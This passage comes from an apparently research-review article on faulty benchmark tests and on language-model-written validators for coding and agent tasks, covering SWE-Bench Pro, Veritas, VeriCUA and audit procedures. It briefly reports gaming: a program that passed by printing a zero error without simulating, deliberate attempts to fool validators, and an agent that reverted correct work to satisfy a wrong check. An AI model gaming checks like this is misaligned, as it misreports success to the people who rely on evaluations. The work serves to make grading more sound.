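The 30% includes tests that enforce unstated details, descriptions that leave out requirements, descriptions that mislead, and tests that let incomplete work pass because they check too little, so it isn't a false negative rate. The engineers considered tests that check too little the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review. Over-strict tests were the most common problem, according to *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, a post by Faros AI, which sells its own way of grading code. An over-strict test differs little from an incomplete description, since in both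 cases the agent has to meet a requirement that nobody gave it.

Some tests contradict the instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a task whose description called for a single space but whose hidden test required two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another task whose tests came from a version of the software in which "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of", so a correct implementation failed.

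Aggarwal and Hu estimated the share of over-strict tests directly. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable, correct fix would fail. This flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and 23% of SWE-bench Verified's. On tasks already known to be over-strict or sound, the method caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. The sound tasks all came from SWE-bench Verified, so the error rate on SWE-Bench Pro could be higher. The 35% exceeds OpenAI's total for all kinds of fault, probably because one reasonable fix that fails is enough for a flag, even if most developers would never write it.

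### What happens when tests are loosened

To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests of 108 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They then regraded 2,186 patches (proposed code changes) that had failed the original tests for the fix but had broken nothing else. Under the looser tests, 61% passed.

A weaker test will pass more patches even if the original wasn't too strict. As a comparison, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 patches that had failed the original tests then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported problem but missed a related case that the original test had covered, so the loosened tests had passed incorrect patches.

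The procedure still required each loosened test to fail on the unfixed code and to accept the reference fix and other patches that had passed before. These checks can show that a test isn't too strict for known solutions, but not that it is strict enough. One loosened test accepted any absolute path that named pylint (a program that checks Python code), including a wrong one such as "/tmp/pylint".

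Counting every newly passing patch as a success would raise the score of each of the top 30 agents by 33 to 60 of the 500 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu treat this as an upper limit. Tests on the same benchmark can also be too weak. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests and found that 19.78% of 11,041 patches accepted by the original tests were wrong. Under the stronger tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

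### Making the instruction more exact

Adding the missing requirement to the instruction avoids weakening the test. SWE-Bench Pro does this in a requirements section for each task, but the LessWrong audit of 100 random tasks found that these sections often include implementation details that no test checks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision that repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, reports that wordy requirements often copied the reference fix. An agent can then pass by following the described solution, with less need to work out its own.

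It is hard to add just enough detail to a task description. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents. In 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, the tests rejected an alternative fix that a language model considered reasonable. The auditors usually tried to repair a task by adding the missing requirement. They accepted a repair only if it didn't reveal the solution and the repaired task passed the whole audit. Only 184 of 588 attempts met both conditions.

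Careful task writing can prevent much of the problem. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) looked for tests that depend on names or file paths the agent cannot infer. In one benchmark, 25 of 98 graded milestones had such a test. Parts of the software with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for comparable parts without one. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of agents largely unchanged. In four other benchmarks, the problem affected a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions came from release notes or language model summaries, but almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

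Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) keeps its instructions short and natural and adapts the tests to each solution. An AI agent writes these tests from human experts' recipes. The tests can allow for designs that nobody foresaw, but they may be stricter for some solutions than for others.

### Defects in a software-revival benchmark

Liu and colleagues report 28 validator defects in their coding benchmark, ReviveBench. It has ten tasks in which an agent restores software that no longer runs, and 13 in which it rebuilds an industrial program, such as a circuit simulator, from a specification. Of the defects, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. These counts don't give an error rate, because one defect can affect many runs. The imbalance may partly reflect how people look for defects, since an unexpected failure is more likely to prompt an investigation than a pass.

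Some tolerances were too tight for any agent that followed the instructions. Liu and colleagues had checked each validator by running the reference program through it, but this can't reveal the problem when the reference answers and the grading formulas share the same assumptions. They therefore solved every case by the method in the specification and measured the error. The prescribed methods couldn't meet four of the tolerances, and they deleted one case because they couldn't show that its threshold was achievable.

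Agreement between agents exposed other defects. In an accounting task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference answer, which included a scale factor the specification never defined. But agreement doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. In another task, four solutions agreed on an area and the reference was still right. The program that produced the reference had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring it, but the grading code had not.

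Both false positives came from checks that were too loose. In a chip-design task, the validator gave full marks for passing at least 90% of cases, so a program that got 12 of 13 designs right passed even though the validator had proved the other one wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that percentage tolerances suit numerical agreement but not checks in which a single failure proves an error. In a fluid-simulation task, the validator accepted an error measure reported by the agent's own program. A 134-line program passed every check without simulating any fluid, by evaluating formulas printed in the specification and reporting that measure as zero.

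## Writing validators with language models and testing them

Xie and colleagues spent about two hours on the evaluation of each OSWorld task, and developers who train agents may want thousands of tasks. Many tasks they collect from real use have no validator. Expert review is slow too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded 68% of them. Researchers have therefore begun using language models to write validators.

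Writing a validator is harder than doing the task, because an agent needs only one way to succeed, while the validator has to accept every correct run and reject every failed one. If the task is to assign ticket 412 to Priya, the validator has to accept a run that sets the priority first or works through the API. Its author has to separate what the instruction requires from the incidental details of one solution.

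Writing validators with a language model also poses practical difficulties. The model explores the live environment while it writes, but the finished validator may have access to only the final database. Some requirements, such as getting confirmation before a refund, are in company policy but not in the task. Programmers usually test their code on examples, but the runs that the validator will judge don't exist yet.

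### Validators that reject everything

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, measured how well models write validators for 222 tasks from six benchmarks, including AppWorld, τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified. For each task, a model received the instruction and environment that an agent would get, and wrote a program that returns pass or fail. The researchers then ran the programs on 4,993 hidden cases:

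- 1,566 correct solutions (222 reference solutions and 1,344 valid variants)
- 3,427 wrong solutions (2,629 ordinary errors, such as unfinished work or a wrong value, and 798 deliberate attempts to fool the validator)

Nineteen models wrote validators with the same scaffold. Their recall ranged from 21% to 70%, while they correctly rejected 79% to 96% of wrong solutions. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, with 67% recall and 95% correct rejection. The averages over all 19 models varied with the type of task:

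| Type of task | What the validator judges | Tasks | Recall | Correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The functions the agent called and their arguments | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| State | The agent's interactions and the data they produce | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Code | A proposed change to a code repository | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

No model reached 50% recall on the state tasks, which suggests that state-based checks are hard for models to write. The three groups contain different tasks, so the result doesn't show that a finished state-based check is less accurate than other checks. A validator often had to replay the agent's recorded actions in a copy of the environment to get the end state. Eight faulty validators that Yin and colleagues examined rejected all their correct runs before replaying anything, so those errors came from checks on the record of the run, not from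 comparing data.

In the records of nine models, validators that rejected every case, right or wrong, accounted for 88% to 96% of false rejections. In one set of 222 validators written by GPT-6 Astra, 75 rejected everything. The other 147 accepted 979 of their 1,015 correct solutions, or 96%. Validators were therefore typically either good or useless, and testing each one on a single correct solution would have exposed all 75 useless ones.

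GPT-5.6 Sol's state validators accepted none of the deliberate attacks, but a validator that rejects everything would do the same, and these accepted only 23% of correct solutions.

The faulty validators often checked for a condition that the task didn't require. In a banking task, one validator's list of permitted tools left out a harmless query, and it rejected all nine correct runs for using that query. In a shopping task, another had to check that an order contained three office items. Its list of office words included "keyboard", "chair" and "headset" but not "headphones", so it counted only two items and rejected all nine correct runs.

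Models could test their draft validators on solutions they wrote themselves, but these tests often contained the same mistake as the validator. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty validators. Eight had passed a correct solution during testing, but each of those solutions happened to meet the validator's mistaken condition. The model finished the other eight without a correct solution ever passing. Yin and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures, so the counts don't show how common each cause is.

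Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort changed its overall score by at most 1.3 points and made its state validators slightly worse. The model could run code in the environment up to 20 times per task, for exploring and testing combined. At high effort, it used all 20 runs on most state and code tasks, and on τ²-bench it often did so before writing a first draft.

Doing the task before writing its validator can help. For one task, exchanging a shop item, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out the exchange and saved the resulting data for comparison. Its validator judged all 17 cases correctly. With a different scaffold, the same model worked out the expected exchange without completing it, and the validator it wrote rejected all nine correct runs.

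### Veritas and the priority of state

Zhang and colleagues designed Veritas to address the practical difficulties they had identified. It adds three things to OpenCode, an existing coding agent:

- An evidence header lists what the validator will be able to see when it judges a run. If none of that evidence can settle a requirement, the model must leave the requirement unchecked and not invent a test for it.
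- A library holds 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking. The model looks up the ones that apply to the task.
- Nine authoring principles tell the model, for example, to use the loosest comparison that still separates right from wrong, and to make sure that the finished file loads.

The header also ranks the evidence. If comparing the data before and after the run can settle a requirement, the result of that comparison stands, whatever the agent wrote in the transcript. The transcript counts only for what the data can't show, such as whether the agent warned the customer about a fee.

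One banking task shows the effect of this rule. The agent has to verify a customer's identity, which adds a record to the database. Zhang and colleagues took a correct run and removed the verification step, but kept the conversation in which the customer gives her date of birth. A validator written by plain OpenCode accepted the conversation as proof of verification. The Veritas validator required the database record, so it rejected the run.

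To compare scaffolds, the researchers measured agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts, using Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two validators agree on 90% of runs and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues counted a missing verdict as a disagreement. All the scaffolds in this comparison used the same model, GLM-5.2:

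| Benchmark | Plain OpenCode | Best of seven plain scaffolds | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

Veritas came first on all four, but some of its leads are small. On τ²-bench, it beat the best plain scaffold, Claude Code, by 0.061, which is less than the 0.083 difference between two runs of plain Claude Code. The gain over plain OpenCode is larger and more convincing. Part of that gain may depend on the rule library, whose airline and banking rules come from other τ²-bench tasks and the titles of the benchmark's policy documents. A company without such a collection might gain less.

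The additions don't help every agent. They lowered Claude Code's agreement on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, and Codex's on Terminal-Bench. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, plain Codex beat Veritas on all three execution benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

Extra information can make validators worse. Without the authoring principles, Veritas's agreement on τ²-bench fell to 0.250, well below plain OpenCode's. The model used the header and the rules to write more checks, which rejected more correct runs. Even with the principles, Veritas's Terminal-Bench validators accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, although they rejected 97% of runs in which the agent did nothing.

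Agreement with official verdicts is also an imperfect measure, because official validators make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested the official validators for 146 τ²-bench tasks on runs already known to be correct or incorrect. On 33 tasks, the validator accepted at least one near miss, a run with one step missing or one value slightly wrong. On another 24, the database comparison passed an agent that did nothing. No validator rejected a harmless variation. The researchers used only the 89 tasks whose validators got every case right. By contrast, WebArena's official validators wrongly rejected more runs than they wrongly accepted.

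Test runs can also fail to show that a generated validator is too lenient. In a protein task, two plain scaffolds produced validators that relied on a guessed answer and rejected the reference solution. The Veritas validators checked only whether the agent's answer had the right format and listed the right kind of amino acid. They judged all seven test runs correctly, but every wrong run had a missing or damaged answer file. An agent that guessed plausible positions could still pass.

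### When the starting data changes

Benchmarks often reuse a validator with different starting data. If the validator stores an answer computed from the original data, it could reject correct runs and accept wrong ones.

In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this on 48 tasks, using Agent-Diff's copies of office services. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each wrote two validators per task, or 96 per model. The researchers kept the validators' code and the task instructions the same, but changed the starting data so that the correct result was different. They also replayed the old correct decision in the new data, where it was wrong.

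| Validators with no errors, out of 96 | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| On the original data | 89 | 83 |
| On the changed data | 83 | 81 |
| On the changed data and the replayed decision | 82 | 79 |
| Rewritten for the changed data, same tests | 82 | 86 |

Most validators followed the new data. Rewriting them improved results modestly for Pro and not at all for Flash, so remembered answers caused only some of the errors.

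The errors that did occur would matter on a help desk. One instruction named a user, Elena, and both of Flash's validators had stored her identifier. When the name belonged to a different user in the new data, both validators rejected every correct run. Another instruction was to reassign an item and "keep its initial status". One of Pro's validators had stored the original status, "Active". In the new data the item started as "Dormant", so the validator rejected agents that left the status alone and accepted one that changed it to "Active". Pro's other validator compared the status before and after the run, and judged both versions correctly.

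In a separate experiment, Ning and colleagues let the models read the starting data before writing validators. This raised the average of recall and correct rejection by about 12 percentage points for both models, compared with writing from the instruction and documentation alone. A model therefore needs to see the data before it writes a validator, but the validator's code still has to read the current data each time it runs.

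A false rejection can also cause a real failure if an agent acts on it. Ning and colleagues used 44 of the validators to decide when an agent should stop. If the validator rejected the work, the agent received a general message to continue, up to twice. In one task, the agent had correctly assigned issues to the current Backend team, but the validator checked for the old team. After the rejection, the agent moved two issues to the old team, and the validator accepted the result.

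Of the 33 validators with no errors on the changed data, 32 led to correct results from both points at which the researchers tested them, compared with only one of the 11 validators with errors. Telling the agent to keep checking its work, with no validator, did better overall. From partly finished runs, agents reached 42 correct results out of 44 with this instruction, compared with 33 with the validators.

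### Inspecting the application first

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of checking an agent's runs in an application that has no validator. In the simpler method, a model writes one script per task from the instruction and a general description of the device. The script has full access to the device and runs once. The second method, also called VeriCUA, first examines the application's folders, databases and other details. It then lists the task's requirements, writes checks for them and chooses further checks if any requirement remains unsettled.

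The comparison used AndroidWorld, OSWorld and ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software, with the official validators as the standard:

| Benchmark | Method | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Generated script | 77.8% | 84.8% | 16.9% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 90.6% | 87.9% | 7.7% |
| OSWorld | Generated script | 70.6% | 78.1% | 25.9% |
| OSWorld | VeriCUA | 80.3% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
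| ScienceBoard | Generated script | 50.9% | 72.5% | 21.7% |
| ScienceBoard | VeriCUA | 77.4% | 60.0% | 5.4% |

The scripts were least precise on ScienceBoard, where they sometimes looked for data in the wrong place. VeriCUA made far fewer false positives on all three benchmarks. In one AndroidWorld task, the user asked for one video but the agent recorded three. The script passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

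VeriCUA's recall was lower on OSWorld and ScienceBoard, partly because it declined to give a verdict on 18% to 30% of runs, which the table counts as fails. Counting them this way suits a developer selecting successful runs for training, who can do without some good ones, but it would lower an agent's score on a benchmark.

The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of looking at the application first, because VeriCUA also had a record of the data before the run, could make several checks and used more than twice as much text from the model. Some of the official verdicts may also be wrong. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld to mistakes by the official validator. Counting those 18 as successes would raise VeriCUA's precision there from 80% to about 93%.

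### Automatic repair

When a generated validator fails a test, a model can use the result to fix it. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, describe a pipeline in which four models produce the parts of a desktop task in turn:

1. The first writes the instruction and specifies details such as filenames and values.
2. Another creates the starting state.
3. A third writes the validator.
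4. The last creates one successful end state and several near misses, for example by omitting a step or changing a value.

An ordinary program then runs the validator on all these states. The starting state must score close to zero, the successful state must get full marks, and every near miss must get less. If any condition fails, the third model receives the evidence and rewrites the validator. The fourth then makes new end states, and the tests start again. The loop continues until the task passes or the repair budget runs out.

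This loop would catch a validator that rejects everything, because the validator has to accept the successful state. But with only one successful state, the loop can miss a validator that is too strict, like the one that accepted only Friday when the instruction said "next week".

Veritas includes a more limited repair. It rewrites a validator once if the code crashes or accepts a result known to be wrong, and keeps the new version only if it passes the same test. A validator that rejects every correct run isn't rewritten, although false rejections are the more common mistake.

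*STAGE-Claw*, by Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), uses a separate model to check each task. The model builds the environment twice to see whether the starting data is the same, and checks whether the scoring is objective and executable. Tasks that fall short go back for repair, with an average of 2.67 rounds. Each accepted task took one to two hours and cost $35 to $40, which covers the environment, instruction and validator. People still reviewed every accepted task.

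Repairs to validators also need testing for new errors. Ning and colleagues examined 149 false rejections and found that 109 came from how the validators represented values or identifiers. Targeted edits, made with a model's help, changed all 149 verdicts to passes. The edited validators also rejected all 18 available wrong results, but four of the 22 validators had no wrong result to be tested on.

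### A test procedure

Yin and colleagues audited the official validators in their benchmark before using them as a standard, and Zhang and colleagues did the same with a similar set of tests. Together, the two audits suggest a procedure that works for validators written by people or models. Suppose a model has written a validator for ticket 412 with four checks:

- **Assignee:** ticket 412 belongs to user 27, who is Priya.
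- **Priority:** the priority is High.
- **Other fields:** nothing else in ticket 412 has changed, apart from the time of the last edit.
- **Other records:** nothing else in the database has changed, apart from the activity log.

The author then prepares runs whose correct verdicts are known and applies six tests:

| Test | Runs to use | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | The agent does nothing | Fail |
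| Reference solution | The agent assigns Priya, sets High and saves | Pass |
| Valid alternatives | It sets the priority first, uses the API, or opens ticket 413 and goes back without editing it | All pass |
| Near misses | It makes only one of the two changes, also moves the due date, or also edits ticket 413 | All fail |
| Repetition | All the runs above, three times each from a fresh start | The same verdict each time |
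| Deleted checks | All the runs above, with one check removed from the validator at a time | At least one verdict changes for each check |

The reference solution may fail at first, for instance because the fourth check doesn't allow for the automatic update to Priya's total of open tickets. The valid alternatives can expose similar faults. For example, the validator may reject one because it marked ticket 413 as read, which is harmless.

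Near misses are necessary because rejecting an idle agent is easy. On the 33 τ²-bench tasks whose validators accepted a near miss, those validators did reject an agent that did nothing, but caught on average only 53% of the near misses. The best near misses break one condition each, so that deleting the matching check changes the verdict:

| Check removed | Run that now passes |
|---|---|
| Assignee | Sets only the priority |
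| Priority | Assigns the ticket but leaves the priority at Medium |
| Other fields | Makes both changes and moves the due date |
| Other records | Makes both changes and edits ticket 413 |

A run that edited ticket 413 instead of ticket 412 would be less useful for testing the effect of deleting a check, because it fails three of the four checks and would still fail if any one were deleted. If deleting a check changes no verdict, either the check is redundant or the author needs another near miss. Abrich's method instead edited the runs and left the validator unchanged.

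Repeating a test matters most when the validator includes an LLM judge or depends on timing. Zhang and colleagues gave the MCP-Atlas benchmark's judge identical input twice, with its temperature set to zero, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

An unexpected verdict can also mean that the test run has the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues altered the results of Terminal-Bench's reference solutions in 133 ways, and the official tests accepted 44 of the altered versions. A manual review found that 34 of those still met every requirement, often because the alteration had removed only a printed message. The other ten revealed gaps in the tests.

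The audits have found serious faults in established benchmarks. Yin and colleagues removed 45 of their 267 original tasks, including 35 from Terminal-Bench where the code counted skipped tests as passes.

The ticket validator could pass all six tests even though its first check hard-codes Priya's identifier, 27. In a new copy of the help desk, Priya might be user 31 and Sam user 27. The validator would then reject an agent that chose Priya and accept one that chose Sam. It should look up Priya's identifier in the starting data, and the author should repeat the tests with data in which that identifier is different.

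Estimating the validator's recall and false positive rate requires a labelled sample of real runs. These tests aren't enough, because the author chose the runs and real agents fail in other ways.
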